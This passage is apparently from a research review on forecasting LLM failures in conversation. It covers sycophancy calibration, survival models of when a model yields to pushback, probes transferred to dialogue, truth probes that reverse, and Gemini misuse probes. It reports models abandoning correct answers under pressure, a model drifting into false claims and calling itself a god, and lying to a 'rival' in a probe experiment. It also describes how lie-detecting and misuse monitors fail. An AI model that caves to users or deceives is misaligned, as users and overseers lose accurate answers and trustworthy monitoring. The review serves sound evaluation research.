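A system can also correct the model's confidence according to how the user made a suggestion. Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2025), in *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, start from Platt scaling, a standard way to turn a raw score Z into a probability p:

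log(p / (1 − p)) = αZ + β

Their method, SyRoUP, adds terms for the user's behavior:

log(p / (1 − p)) = αZ + β + γᵤ + δᵤZ

The label u stands for one of four cases: no suggestion, a suggestion without stated confidence, a suggestion the user is about 20% sure of, or one the user is about 80% sure of. Each case has its own γ, which shifts the probability up or down, and its own δ, which changes the weight on the model's score.

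The Brier skill score measures the share of the variation in correctness that a predictor explains. On a task of forecasting how conversations such as negotiations will turn out, with token probability as the raw score, SyRoUP raised the skill score from −0.55% to 5.01%. In that test, users who claimed to be 80% sure were right 80% of the time. When users' stated confidence was unrelated to whether they were right, the skill score barely changed for token probability (−0.14% to 0.19%) and fell for the two other raw scores. Most of SyRoUP's improvement therefore comes from information about how reliable the user is. Even its best score on this task leaves about 95% of the variation unexplained.

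The suggestion also appears in the same prompt as the question, so the model has no earlier answer to give up. Still, the study illustrates why a predictor needs some record of the user's influence. Only 1.5% of the model explanations that human raters examined mentioned relying on the user's suggestion, although half of the cases contained a wrong suggestion.

### Long-run accuracy under repeated questioning

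Some forecasts concern the average over many conversations. He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, asked models multiple-choice questions and then sent the same message nine times: "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong". They treat the answer as a system with two states, right and wrong. Each turn, a fixed share l of the right answers becomes wrong, and a fixed share g of the wrong answers becomes right:

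next accuracy = accuracy × (1 − l) + (1 − accuracy) × g

Accuracy stops changing when the losses equal the gains, which happens at

long-run accuracy = g / (g + l)

Suppose a model loses 10% of its right answers and fixes 15% of its wrong ones each turn. Its long-run accuracy is 0.15 / (0.10 + 0.15), or 60%. Each turn closes a quarter of the gap to 60%, so a model that starts at 90% falls to 82.5%, then 76.9%, then 72.7%, and one that starts at 40% rises to 45%, then 48.8%. Lee's threshold uses the same formula for a single challenge. The formula explains why GPT-4.1-nano, which lost accuracy on school-level mathematics, gained about 2 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test on which it started at around 10%.

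The forecasting model predicts average accuracy well within the observed turns. After ten turns of "Think again" on mathematics, its forecast was off by 0.4 points for GPT-4.1-nano and 3.8 points for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Its long-run predictions are less reliable. With "Are you sure?", Gemini's accuracy never fell below 36.4% in ten turns, yet the formula puts its long-run accuracy at 25.8%. That would require Gemini to keep giving up correct answers at the same rate indefinitely. More likely, it gives up the less certain ones early and the rest more slowly. Lee's finding that less certain answers are easier to dislodge supports this.

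For the same reason, the two-state model can't identify which conversations are at risk. At any turn, it assigns every right answer the same chance of becoming wrong, so its AUROC among right answers is exactly 0.5.

He and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict whether Gemma 3 4B would change its answer at the next turn. They balanced the data so that guessing would score 0.50. When the challenge was "Think again", the probe scores reached 0.89 by the third layer and stayed there. When it was "You are wrong", they peaked at 0.58 and ranged from 0.51 to 0.55 in the later layers. He and colleagues call these figures accuracy in the text but predicted probabilities in a figure caption, and they give no error bars.

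The score of 0.89 is high, but it is unclear what the probe detected. Because the signal is complete by the third layer, it may reflect something simple in the text, such as earlier changes of answer. The researchers also don't say whether they kept all turns of a question together when they split the data into training and test sets. If they didn't, the probe could have recognised questions on which the model wavers. The label covered any change of answer, including corrections. The probe was barely better than guessing when the model received the message that most resembles a real objection.

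### Forecasting the turn at which a model gives way

Models often resist for a while. In an example from *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026), a model correctly denies that swimming straight after a meal causes dangerous cramps, holds out through three rounds of pushback and gives way at turn 5. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the time until death or relapse, is made for this kind of event. Its central quantity is the hazard, the chance of failing at turn t among conversations that have not failed before:

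h(t) = P(failure at t | no failure before t)

The chance of surviving through turn t is the product of the chances of surviving each turn:

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

If the hazards for three successive turns are 10%, 10% and 20%, the model's chance of getting through all three without failing is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 65%. The method can also use conversations that ended without a failure, because they show that the model lasted at least that many turns.

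Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, applied this to nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. They kept only conversations in which the first answer was right, followed it with up to eight challenges and recorded the first wrong answer. This gave them 36,951 turns. Their predictors were the model's identity, the subject and difficulty of the question, the length of the user's message and three measures of "semantic drift". One of these compares each user message with the previous one by turning both into lists of numbers that represent their meaning:

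drift = 1 − cosine similarity

Another, cumulative drift, adds these values up over the conversation. None of the predictors uses the model's confidence.

The best versions had a concordance of 0.874. Concordance is the probability that, of two conversations, the one that failed earlier had the higher predicted risk, so random guessing would score 0.5. Abrupt changes between messages were associated with much higher risk, and cumulative drift with lower risk. Li and colleagues conclude that models adapt to gradual change.

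The first result may have a simpler explanation. The challenges were eight fixed templates, from "Are you sure?" to an insult, and two of them inserted a wrong answer. The drift between two messages therefore depends mostly on which template followed which, and a large drift may only mean that the second template was a more effective challenge.

Cumulative drift has a more basic problem, because it grows with every turn a conversation survives. If each message differs from the last by 0.5, a conversation that fails at turn 2 has a total drift of 0.5, and one that lasts to turn 8 has a total of 3.5. In a statistical model fitted to these totals, more drift will go with longer survival, even if drift has no effect.

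Whether this happened depends on how the statistical model uses the totals. Li and colleagues' best models, known as accelerated failure time models, predict the logarithm of the failure time T from one set of features Z for the whole conversation:

log T = θ·Z + σε

Here θ holds the feature weights, and σε is random variation. The researchers say Z contains conversation-level summaries of drift. If the summaries cover every turn up to the failure, they reveal how long the conversation lasted, which is what the model is supposed to predict.

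Li and colleagues found the same protective effect with a Cox model, which allows drift to change from turn to turn. A correctly fitted Cox model compares conversations that have reached the same turn, so longer conversations get no automatic advantage. Selection could still produce the effect, because a conversation that has survived several abrupt changes probably involves a question the model answers reliably, and its risk would have been low anyway. Li and colleagues also define high-risk conversations as the quarter with the most cumulative drift and report that these fail sooner, after a median of 4.2 turns. They don't reconcile this with their claim that cumulative drift protects against failure.

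The accuracy figures are also suspicious. At turn 8, one of the best models has a Brier score of 0.000 and another has 0.027. It is implausible that message wording, subject and difficulty could predict almost perfectly which conversations last to the end. Either the features contained information about conversation length, or the calculation handled the surviving conversations in an unusual way.

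### The early-warning monitor

Li and colleagues turned one of these models into a monitor. At each turn, it estimates the risk of failure within the next two:

risk = 1 − S(t + 2) / S(t)

If a model has an 80% chance of reaching turn 3 without giving way and a 60% chance of reaching turn 5, its risk of giving way by turn 5 is 25% once it has reached turn 3. The monitor raises an alert when this risk passes a threshold chosen on the training data.

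The method gave at least one alert before the failure in 76% of the conversations that failed, with a median warning of two turns. It also raised an alert in 19% of the conversations that did not fail. A simple threshold on drift caught 62% of failures and raised false alerts in 32% of the conversations that did not fail. These figures come from only 140 conversations, of which 88 failed. The researchers set aside a fifth of the full dataset for testing, which should be at least 800 conversations, and they don't explain the difference.

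The alerts look more reliable in this test than they would where failures are less common. About 67 of the 77 conversations with an alert went on to fail. If only one conversation in twenty failed, the same detection and false-alarm rates would make about 17% of alerts correct. Longer conversations would also give the monitor more chances to raise a false alert.

The larger doubt is whether the monitor could run live. At turn 3 of an eight-turn conversation, it could use the drift over the first three turns but not a summary of all eight. The researchers describe the risk as changing during the conversation, but the formula ensures this simply because t increases. They do not say that they recalculated the drift features from only the turns seen so far. If they used the full summaries, the 76% and the two turns of warning relied on later turns that a live monitor would not have.

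One could easily check this by rebuilding the features at each turn from the messages up to that point, then comparing the monitor with a version that uses only the turn number, the model and the difficulty of the question. Adding the model's first-turn confidence would make the test more useful, since in Lee's experiments that confidence alone predicted fairly well which answers the model would change after an objection.

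## Probes trained on single prompts and applied to dialogue

A probe takes almost no compute to run at every turn, but labelled conversations are much scarcer than labelled questions, so it would be convenient to train a probe on single prompts and then run it during conversations. Kamiński and colleagues tested this with probes that predict whether the model has enough information to answer. This differs from predicting a wrong answer, but a model that answers too early, as in the snowball problem, will often be wrong.

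### From unanswerable questions to unfinished conversations

The probes were trained on six sets of about 600 questions, half of them answerable. In two sets, the unanswerable questions were mathematics problems missing a necessary quantity. In another two, they came with a passage that did not contain the answer. In the last two, they asked about things nobody knows, such as whether people invented or discovered mathematics.

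On new questions from the same set, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.94 to 0.98 across six open models. They also transferred between sets where information was missing in the same way, with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.97 between the two mathematics sets and 0.77 to 0.90 between the two sets with passages. Probes trained on one of the sets of unknowable questions reached only 0.46 to 0.57 on one of the mathematics sets. A classifier based only on which words occurred identified the unknowable questions with an AUROC of 0.94, so those probes may have learned a style of question.

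The researchers then applied the probes, unchanged, to 1,661 turn-states from 423 short conversations in which the user reveals a task piece by piece. A turn-state counts as underspecified until the user has given everything the task requires. For comparison, they trained new probes on the turn-states.

| Model | Single-prompt probe, best layer | Angle between directions | Probe trained on turn-states | Trained probe, within turns 2 to 4 |
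|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.774 | 56.7° | 0.935 | 0.79–0.86 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.845 | 58.7° | 0.934 | 0.79–0.86 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.784 | 73.9° | 0.927 | 0.76–0.84 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 0.789 | 81.2° | 0.925 | 0.76–0.84 |

The first column of results overstates how well the probes work on dialogue. The best layer was always one of the first two, where the model has barely begun to combine words, and Kamiński and colleagues attribute part of the signal to surface text. Finding that layer also required labelled conversations. A developer without them would pick a layer that worked well on single prompts, which would be in the middle or later part of the network. At those layers, the same probes scored between 0.20 and 0.55 in three of the four models.

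A system that relied on these probes would stop asking questions too soon. In 74% to 98% of conversations, depending on the model, the probe classified the information as sufficient before it was. It was early by 1.3 to 2.3 turns on average, in conversations that averaged about four turns.

### What a reversed score means

An AUROC of 0.20 means that the probe gives an answerable turn-state a higher "unanswerable" score than an underspecified one in 80% of comparisons. Reversing the score's sign would therefore give an AUROC of 0.80. But a developer needs labelled conversations to know the sign is wrong, and at a layer where the AUROC is 0.55, reversing it would make the predictor worse. With enough labelled conversations, the developer could train a probe on them directly and get an AUROC of about 0.93.

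A reversal can occur without anything unusual happening inside the model. On one of the mathematics sets, the word-based classifier had an AUROC of 0.24. That set consists of pairs of nearly identical problems, one answerable and one not. If one problem of a pair is in the training data and the other is in the test data, a classifier that matches words will tend to give the test problem the training problem's label, which is always wrong.

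Something similar may happen in the conversations. The training prompts contained complete questions, but one test conversation begins, "I made 6 trays of them." The model can't solve the task from this, but the message doesn't look much like a problem with a missing quantity. As the user adds numbers and conditions, the conversation looks more like the training problems, so the probe's "unanswerable" score could rise while the task is becoming answerable.

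The comparison also changes the kind of task. Only 92 of the conversations were about mathematics, while 164 asked for Python functions and 167 for sentences written from data. Neither of these last two tasks appeared in the single-prompt sets. Applying the same probes to consolidated prompts would show how much of the failure comes from the new tasks and how much from the conversation. The model's own replies seem to matter a little, since removing them from the history raised the best-layer AUROC for Granite from 0.789 to 0.829.

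The angles in the table compare directions in activation space. For each single-prompt set, the researchers subtracted the average activation for answerable prompts from the average for unanswerable ones. They did the same with answerable and underspecified turn-states, then measured the angle between the resulting direction and the closest combination of the single-prompt directions. At 0°, the single-prompt directions would account for the whole difference between the two kinds of turn-state, and at 90° for none of it. The squared cosine of the angle is the share they account for, about 30% for Ministral and 2% for Granite. Random halves of a single-prompt set gave directions 14° to 29° apart, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the larger angles in the table.

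Even so, the angles don't show that models represent missing information differently in conversation. The difference between the averages includes everything that changes as a conversation goes on. Suppose missing information shifts the activations by one unit, in the same direction as in single prompts, and the progress of the conversation shifts them by 1.5 units at right angles to that direction. The measured angle would be 56°, almost the same as Ministral's, even though the direction for missing information had not changed. The single-prompt probe would still score above 0.5 in that case, so the reversed layers need a further explanation. Angles also depend on how the activations are scaled. When the researchers rescaled the activations for a related comparison between single-prompt sets, the gap they had found in all six models disappeared or reversed.

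### What position and word counts can do

Probes trained on turn-states reach AUROCs of about 0.93, but two baselines that don't use the model's activations score about as well. Relative position, the number of the current turn divided by the total number of turns, scores 0.934 on its own, and a classifier that uses only the words in the user's messages scores 0.91.

A live system can't use relative position, because the number of turns still to come is unknown, but it could run the word-based classifier. Relative position scores high here because most of these conversations become answerable near the end, which is a weakness of the test.

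Comparing only turn-states with the same turn number removes some of the effect of position. The trained probes then score 0.79 to 0.81 on average, depending on the model, and the word-based classifier scores 0.79. Relative position still scores 0.88 at turn 3, because the third turn usually completes the task in a three-turn dialogue but not in a five-turn one. The trained probes also did almost as well at their worst layer (0.885) as at their best, which suggests that much of the information they use is simple.

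The activations therefore contain enough information to tell fairly well whether the user has finished, and the single-prompt probes miss a pattern that word counts can detect. The trained probe may only be detecting the user's wording, so its performance doesn't show that it detects the model's own assessment of whether something is missing. The activations could still add information that the words don't provide, even though the trained probe and the word-based classifier perform similarly. The two could make different mistakes, in which case combining them would beat either one.

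### Factuality scores that reverse during a conversation

A probe for missing information should change its output as the user supplies that information, but a probe for whether a statement is true should be more stable, at least for facts that the conversation can't change. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a truth probe can start to score false answers as more factual than true ones.

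They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B and a set of yes/no questions on basic facts, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They gave the model each question with "Yes" as the answer and again with "No", recorded the activations at the answer token, and fitted a logistic regression to distinguish true answers from false ones. The probe produces a raw score φ for each answer, and the margin compares the two answers to each question:

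margin = Σ [φ(question, true answer) − φ(question, false answer)]

If "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2 for the question about sound, that question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores later change to −1 and 2, the question subtracts 3. A negative total means the probe gives the false answers higher scores overall.

Their first probe failed a simple control. When the user announced "opposite day", told the model to give the opposite of every real answer, and a few examples followed, the margin turned negative. A probe trained on questions without any earlier conversation can't distinguish the true answer from the answer the model is supposed to give, because on ordinary questions they are the same. The researchers therefore added opposite-day versions of the questions to the training data, and the new probe identified the true answer even when the instructions called for the false one.

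Even this improved probe reversed in two longer conversations, one in which a model discusses its own consciousness and another in which it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. By the end, the margin was negative for questions about the conversation's topic but still clearly positive for general facts. The model's answers changed similarly, with accuracy falling from 99% to 95% on general facts after either conversation and from 77.8% to zero on questions about chakras.

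The chakra conversation is the stronger evidence, because whether a model has conscious experiences is too uncertain to test a probe against. Both conversations are also extreme, and the researchers tested only a few others.

A probe that classifies general facts correctly during a conversation may therefore still fail on the subject under discussion. Lampinen and colleagues in effect ran this check, because they chose the layer partly by how well the probe classified general facts after the test conversations. The probe passed but still gave the wrong ranking on the topic itself. Pooling general and topic questions can also hide the failure. A probe that is right on 95% of 90 general questions and wrong on all 10 topic questions still has an overall accuracy of 85.5%. The probe also fails where it would be most useful, because it rates as factual the false claims that the model has started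 to make.

The researchers inserted finished transcripts of both conversations into Gemma's history as if it had written the replies. When they instead sent Gemma the user's messages from the consciousness conversation and let it write its own replies, the probe's scores reversed in much the same way. This similarity makes testing easier, because researchers can use one recorded conversation to test several models.

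In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the scores swung depending on which side was speaking. A science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun barely changed them. After the chakra conversation, one more exchange in which the model criticised its own replies moved the scores part of the way back. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma showed somewhat weaker reversals and the 4-billion version showed little change, so the problem may persist in larger models.

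### Confident errors from misleading context

Conversations also contain mistakes, such as a false claim by the user or an error in an earlier reply. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, tested a simpler case, where a single prompt includes a passage with false information. They took 3,000 questions with supporting passages and had a language model rewrite the passages to include plausible errors. Three models then answered each question 15 times with no passage, 15 times with the correct passage and 15 times with the false one. With the false passage, the models gave almost no right answers to many of the questions.

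The researchers estimated uncertainty from the logits, the raw scores a model assigns to possible next tokens before it converts them to probabilities. For the K tokens with the highest logits a₁ to a_K,

uncertainty = K / Σ (aₖ + 1)

In their example, Qwen2.5-7B has to name the president of the United States. Without a passage, it gives the outdated answer Joe Biden. The five logits shown add up to 107.15, so the uncertainty is 5 / 112.15, or 0.045. When a false passage states that an "Oliver Trump" won the 2024 election, the model starts to write that name, the logits add up to 144.65, and the uncertainty falls to 0.033. Uncertainty also fell in all three models on questions they mostly answered correctly without a passage and mostly got wrong with a false one.

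This measure has a flaw, because raising every logit by the same amount lowers the measured uncertainty without changing any probability. In the example, though, the ordinary probability of the first token also rises. Agreement among sampled answers probably wouldn't reveal these errors either.

Zhou and colleagues propose probes as a better detector. Their main version averages the activations at selected answer tokens, and its AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.83 on trivia, mathematics and questions that invite common misconceptions. According to the paper's abstract, the probes capture the changes caused by misleading context, but these AUROCs come from ordinary question sets, not the questions with false passages. The experiment with false passages shows that a model can become more confident as false context misleads it, but does not show whether a probe would detect this.

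### Long and multi-turn inputs in practice

Google has deployed probes with its Gemini models to detect users who want help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests behind them. These probes flag harmful requests rather than wrong answers, but the tests show how well probes work when the input gets longer or the evidence is spread over several turns. The table gives error rates for four probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classified the same inputs from their text.

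| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long-input attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless multi-turn conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 4.9% |
| Selected probe, highest 10-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
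| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 19.7% |

The linear probe fails on long inputs because it averages token scores over the whole input. If a 100-token request scores 5 per token in an input of 900,000 tokens, and the rest score −1 each, the average is −0.999, almost the same as without the request. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but this wasn't enough without training on long inputs. The selected probe computes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest, so a short request can still produce a high score.

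This change nearly solved the problem of length, but the selected probe still missed multi-turn attacks about three times as often as short ones. A lack of examples doesn't explain this, because the training data for all the probes included multi-turn conversations. In these attacks, the user starts with harmless or ambiguous questions and reveals the purpose only over several turns, so there may be no single stretch of ten tokens that looks very suspicious. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about half as many of these attacks as the probe did, but it also flagged more harmless conversations. State errors pose the same difficulty when the evidence lies in the relation between two distant messages, such as the cat at turn 2 and the lilies at turn 45. A probe at the last token avoids the averaging, but it depends on the model having gathered the relevant details there, and Dokme and Heck found that models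 often haven't.

Some probes do better outside their training format. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trained probes to detect made-up content, using data without dialogue. They scored 0.682 to 0.804 on dialogue, clearly above chance, and 0.837 to 0.943 on question answering. They scored only 0.643 to 0.704 on summaries, even though the training data included summaries, so a drop on dialogue may not be due to the conversation itself.

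In *Don't Ask* (2026), probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity still distinguished high from low levels on turns 2 to 10. The difference was in the right direction for all 32 combinations of model and trait. Probes can evidently remain useful over many turns, at least for general traits that don't depend on combining details from different messages.

### What the probes may be measuring

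When a probe stops working in conversation, the model may have started to represent the same thing differently. Or the probe may have measured something other than its intended target from the start, or relied on surface features of the training prompts. These explanations call for different remedies.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows how a probe can measure the wrong thing without anyone noticing. A model knows a secret bit, 0 or 1, and has to report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained a probe for the true bit on conversations with allies only. In conversations with rivals, its AUROC at the last layer was 0.006, which one might take as a sign that the model had hidden the truth. But with allies, the true bit and the answer the model is supposed to give are always the same, so the training labels cannot show which of them the probe has learned.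 With rivals they are always opposite, and therefore

AUROC for the true bit + AUROC for the required answer = 1

The probe thus detected the required answer almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.994. A new probe trained on both kinds of conversation identified the true bit perfectly. This second probe had about twice as much training data, and it may only have recovered a copy of the input, because the prompt states the bit. Still, the result shows that a probe's predictions can reverse without the information being lost.

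The same ambiguity explains the opposite-day result and probably much of the reversal in the longer conversations. Adding opposite-day examples separated the truth from one kind of required answer, but not from what the model would say in the role it has taken on, and these differ once a conversation has cast it as a spiritual guide. In the scripted argument, the scores followed whichever side was speaking, which fits this explanation well. Lampinen and colleagues also consider role-play a more likely explanation than a lasting change in what the model represents as true.

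*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence from a test of eight earlier probes. The researchers had models answer factual questions in roles such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most of the probes distinguished these false answers from the truthful answers of an ordinary assistant. However, the two groups had different system prompts, so a probe could succeed by detecting the role. When the researchers compared true and false answers given in the same role, one probe's score on Llama 3.3 70B fell from 0.901 to 0.328 and another's from 0.862 to 0.438.

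A further test measured whether the probes respond to truth or to obedience. The model is told to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. One reply gives 13 in round brackets, which is right but breaks the instruction, and the other gives 11 in square brackets. All but one of the earlier probes scored the obedient wrong answer higher in most comparisons, and the exception had its scores reversed on other tests. A new probe, whose training data included correct answers that broke an instruction, scored 0.976 on the role-play test with true and false answers under the same role. All of these tests used single exchanges, so it is unknown whether the new probe would also work in a long conversation.

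Role-play does not always change probe scores much. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) instructed Llama 3.3 70B to act as historical figures such as Darwin. The model played the roles convincingly, but a truth probe still scored beliefs now known to be false, such as the existence of the luminiferous aether, close to other false statements, with a small shift towards what the character would have believed. An openly declared role may have less effect than a history in which the model appears to have made the claims sincerely, which would also explain why the science fiction story had so little effect. This comparison is only suggestive because the studies used different models and probes.

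Surface features account for much of the apparent success in the experiment by Kamiński and colleagues. They plausibly explain the early-layer scores and why the trained probes and the word counts performed similarly. They don't fully explain the reversal at later layers, where the single-prompt probes may have learned to recognise a gap in an otherwise complete problem rather than the more general condition that the user hasn't finished.

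The evidence that the representation changes is weaker, because the progress of the conversation could produce much of the rotation. One of Jayabahu's experiments does support a change. A probe trained on both allies and rivals, with the bit stated in the prompt, fell to 0.282 when the model had to work the bit out, while a new probe at a deeper layer reached 1.000. The direction a probe needs to read a fact can therefore depend on how the model obtained that fact.

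None of these experiments tests whether a single-prompt probe for correctness detects when a model uses a value the user has since changed, but Jayabahu's argument suggests why it might not. In an ordinary single-prompt hotel request, the user still wants every area they ask for, so the training labels can't distinguish a probe that checks whether a search matches what the user wants now from one that checks only whether it matches something the user said. The latter would miss the error if the model searched in the north after the user had switched to the centre. Training on conversations, as MTCal does, removes the ambiguity only if users change their requests in enough of them.

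## Scoring a whole conversation when the model uses tools

A model that books hotels for a user can fail without writing anything false. If it reserves a room in the north after the user has switched to the centre, the user has the wrong room even if all the model's later messages are accurate. Researchers who study such systems therefore often predict a single score, success or failure, for the whole trajectory, which includes all messages, tool calls and tool results.

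A mistake can decide that outcome well before the run ends. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested models in ALFWorld, a simulated household with chores to finish within 50 steps. Software can check whether each step has taken the model further from its goal. In runs with at least one such error, the first came about a third of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth of the way for Llama-3.1-8B. The models got back to where they had been in about six in ten of these runs, but finished the chore in only 10% (Qwen) and 8% (Llama). Some of these chores were probably harder to begin with, so the first error may not have caused every failure. The models' stated confidence in their action at the first error averaged about 0.85.

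### Combining the turns

The simplest way to score a run is to compute a confidence for each turn and combine them. Suppose one run has turn confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.40 and 0.92, and another has 0.75 at every turn.

| Rule | First run | Second run | Run it rates as safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First turn | 0.95 | 0.75 | First |
| Mean of all turns | 0.79 | 0.75 | First |
| Last turn | 0.92 | 0.75 | First |
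| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.75 | Second |

Whether to use the minimum confidence depends on what happened at turn 3. If the model made a booking it couldn't cancel, the minimum is the better guide. As *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) points out, one failed step can ruin a run however confident the model was at the other steps. If the model only looked something up and then corrected itself, the minimum exaggerates the risk. The minimum also catches a fatal step only if the model was unsure at that step, and the models in ALFWorld mostly weren't.

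Multiplying the confidences may look more principled, since it gives the chance that every turn succeeds if the turns are independent. The two products are almost equal, at 0.315 and 0.316. But turns in a conversation are rarely independent. Lin and colleagues give an example with two steps whose success depends on the same coin toss. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated for both, and the product is 0.25. If both steps succeed on heads, the true chance is 0.5. If one needs heads and the other tails, it is zero. In general, for two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ,

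P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

In ALFWorld the correlation was positive. The product of Qwen's success rates over the first 20 steps was 0.490, while the actual chance of getting that far without an error was 0.622. Calibrating each turn is therefore not enough to calibrate the score for the run.

### A test on four sets of tasks

Bouchard and Chauhan compared the main kinds of score on runs by five models: GPT-4o-mini, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3. They used 200 multi-turn tasks from BFCL-v4, a test of tool use, and three sets of customer-service tasks from τ²-bench (50 airline, 114 retail and 114 telecom). In τ²-bench, a second language model plays the customer and can itself cause some failures.

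The benchmarks score a run as successful or failed mostly by checking its effects. For an airline task, the software repeats the model's tool calls in a fresh copy of the database and compares the result with the correct final state. It also checks that the model told the customer any required facts. Some retail labels also depend on a language model's judgement.

For each task, the researchers recorded one run at temperature zero and three more with some randomness. They used the scores to predict whether the temperature-zero run would succeed. They tested 12 scores based on token probabilities, each combining one of three measures (the probability of the whole action, its length-normalised version or an entropy score) with one of the four rules in the table above.

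For self-assessment, the model reads the transcript up to its last action, along with the company's rules and the list of tools. It then judges whether it completed the task, using either P(True) or verbal confidence.

The remaining scores measure agreement between the main run and the three re-runs. Action-set consistency compares the kinds of action in each pair of runs and averages the result:

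consistency of two runs = (kinds of action in both) / (kinds of action in either)

If one run searches, checks a price and books, and another only searches and books, their consistency is 2/3. This score leaves out the details of each action, so a search in the north counts the same as a search in the centre. It would not detect the use of an outdated value unless that mistake also changed which tools the model used.

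The trajectory equivalence rate can take such details into account. A separate language model judges whether two transcripts reach the same outcome for the customer, even if the steps differ. The score is the share of re-runs judged equivalent to the main run. On 1,365 pairs whose correct label was known from the database, this model identified 93% of the equivalent pairs, and 88% of the pairs it labeled equivalent were correct.

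### No score worked everywhere

Testing the 12 token-probability scores on every combination of five models and four datasets produced 240 AUROCs. Of these, 91 were below 0.5, but only 21 were clearly below it after allowing for chance, and 15 of those 21 were on telecom.

The rule for combining turns made a large difference. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom, the probability of the whole action had an AUROC of 0.725 when averaged over the turns and 0.228 when taken from the first turn alone. But averaging was not a safe default, because on the airline tasks averaged action probabilities performed at about chance or below for all five models. Park and colleagues (2026) also averaged token-probability scores over turns in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, which set out the general framework that Bouchard and Chauhan build on.

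Self-assessment and agreement did better overall but also failed in some settings. P(True) scored 0.75 to 0.85 on BFCL-v4 but 0.23 to 0.66 on airline. The trajectory equivalence rate was 0.868 for Qwen3.5-9B on airline but 0.342 for GPT-4o-mini on telecom.

Bouchard and Chauhan also report an average for each family, calculated by taking the family's best score for each of the 20 combinations and averaging those results. This makes the families look better than they would be in use, because a developer doesn't know in advance which score will be best. The last column below instead averages their rounded results for one fixed score over all 20 combinations.

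| Family | Scores to choose from | Average of the best in each combination | Average of one fixed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 12 | 0.628 | 0.54 (length-normalised, first turn) |
| Self-assessment | 2 | 0.691 | 0.64 (P(True)) |
| Agreement on actions | 4 | 0.705 | 0.66 (action-set consistency) |
| Agreement on outcome | 1 | 0.686 | 0.69 (trajectory equivalence rate) |

Picking the best score after seeing the results also makes noise look like predictive skill. With the amount of noise typical of this study, the best of 12 unrelated, useless scores would have an average AUROC of about 0.58. The effect is smaller for the real scores because they overlap considerably, but it still favors the largest family most. Even so, token probabilities came last of these four. The equivalence rate did not benefit from this selection and has the highest average in the last column.

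Differences between single results are often too small to trust. The 95% margin was typically ±0.10, and ±0.17 in the eight combinations with fewer than 20 successes or fewer than 20 failures. On BFCL-v4, for example, gpt-oss-20b succeeded only 10 times in 200. On airline, the best agreement score beat the best self-assessment score for all five models, but the difference was clear only for Qwen3.5-9B.

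The number of turns alone is a hard predictor of success to beat. When Bouchard and Chauhan rate shorter runs as safer, the AUROC averages 0.66 over the 15 τ²-bench combinations, compared with 0.59 for P(True), 0.64 for action-set consistency and 0.68 for the equivalence rate. Turn count does this well partly because a run that reaches the step limit automatically counts as a failure. The researchers don't test whether combining any of their scores with the turn count improves the prediction, which would be a more useful result.

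All of these scores, including the turn count, describe a finished run. They could help a company choose which conversations a person should review, but only after the model has made the booking.

### What a fresh run can reveal

Resampling only the latest reply takes less compute than re-running the whole task, but it leaves any earlier mistake in the history. In a fresh run, the model does the first search again, and any difference can affect the booking.

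Bouchard and Chauhan tried the method that takes less compute on GPT-4o-mini's 50 airline runs. At each of 647 points where the model had to act, they kept the history fixed and sampled the next action five times. The best score from these samples had an AUROC of 0.588, compared with 0.647 for the equivalence rate with full re-runs.

The result supports the argument only weakly. Only 12 of the 50 runs succeeded, and the 95% interval for the equivalence rate is 0.46 to 0.81. The four scores that compared actions across full re-runs reached only about 0.50 to 0.56, no better than resampling the next action. Any advantage the re-runs had here came from the judge's comparison of outcomes.

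Comparing re-runs, like other agreement scores, misses mistakes that the model makes every time. Across τ²-bench, the judge found the same outcome in 95% of pairs where both runs succeeded, 22% where one succeeded and one failed, and 40% where both failed. Agreement therefore generally suggests success, but Qwen2.5-7B failed all four attempts at 31 of the 50 airline tasks, and its action-set consistency on those 50 tasks had an AUROC of only 0.22.

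Another limit is that each re-run takes about as much computation as the original task and needs a person or simulator to play the user again. Lin and colleagues also point out that, outside a test environment, repeating a run that sends a message or deletes a file changes the environment it is supposed to measure.

### Carrying uncertainty forward

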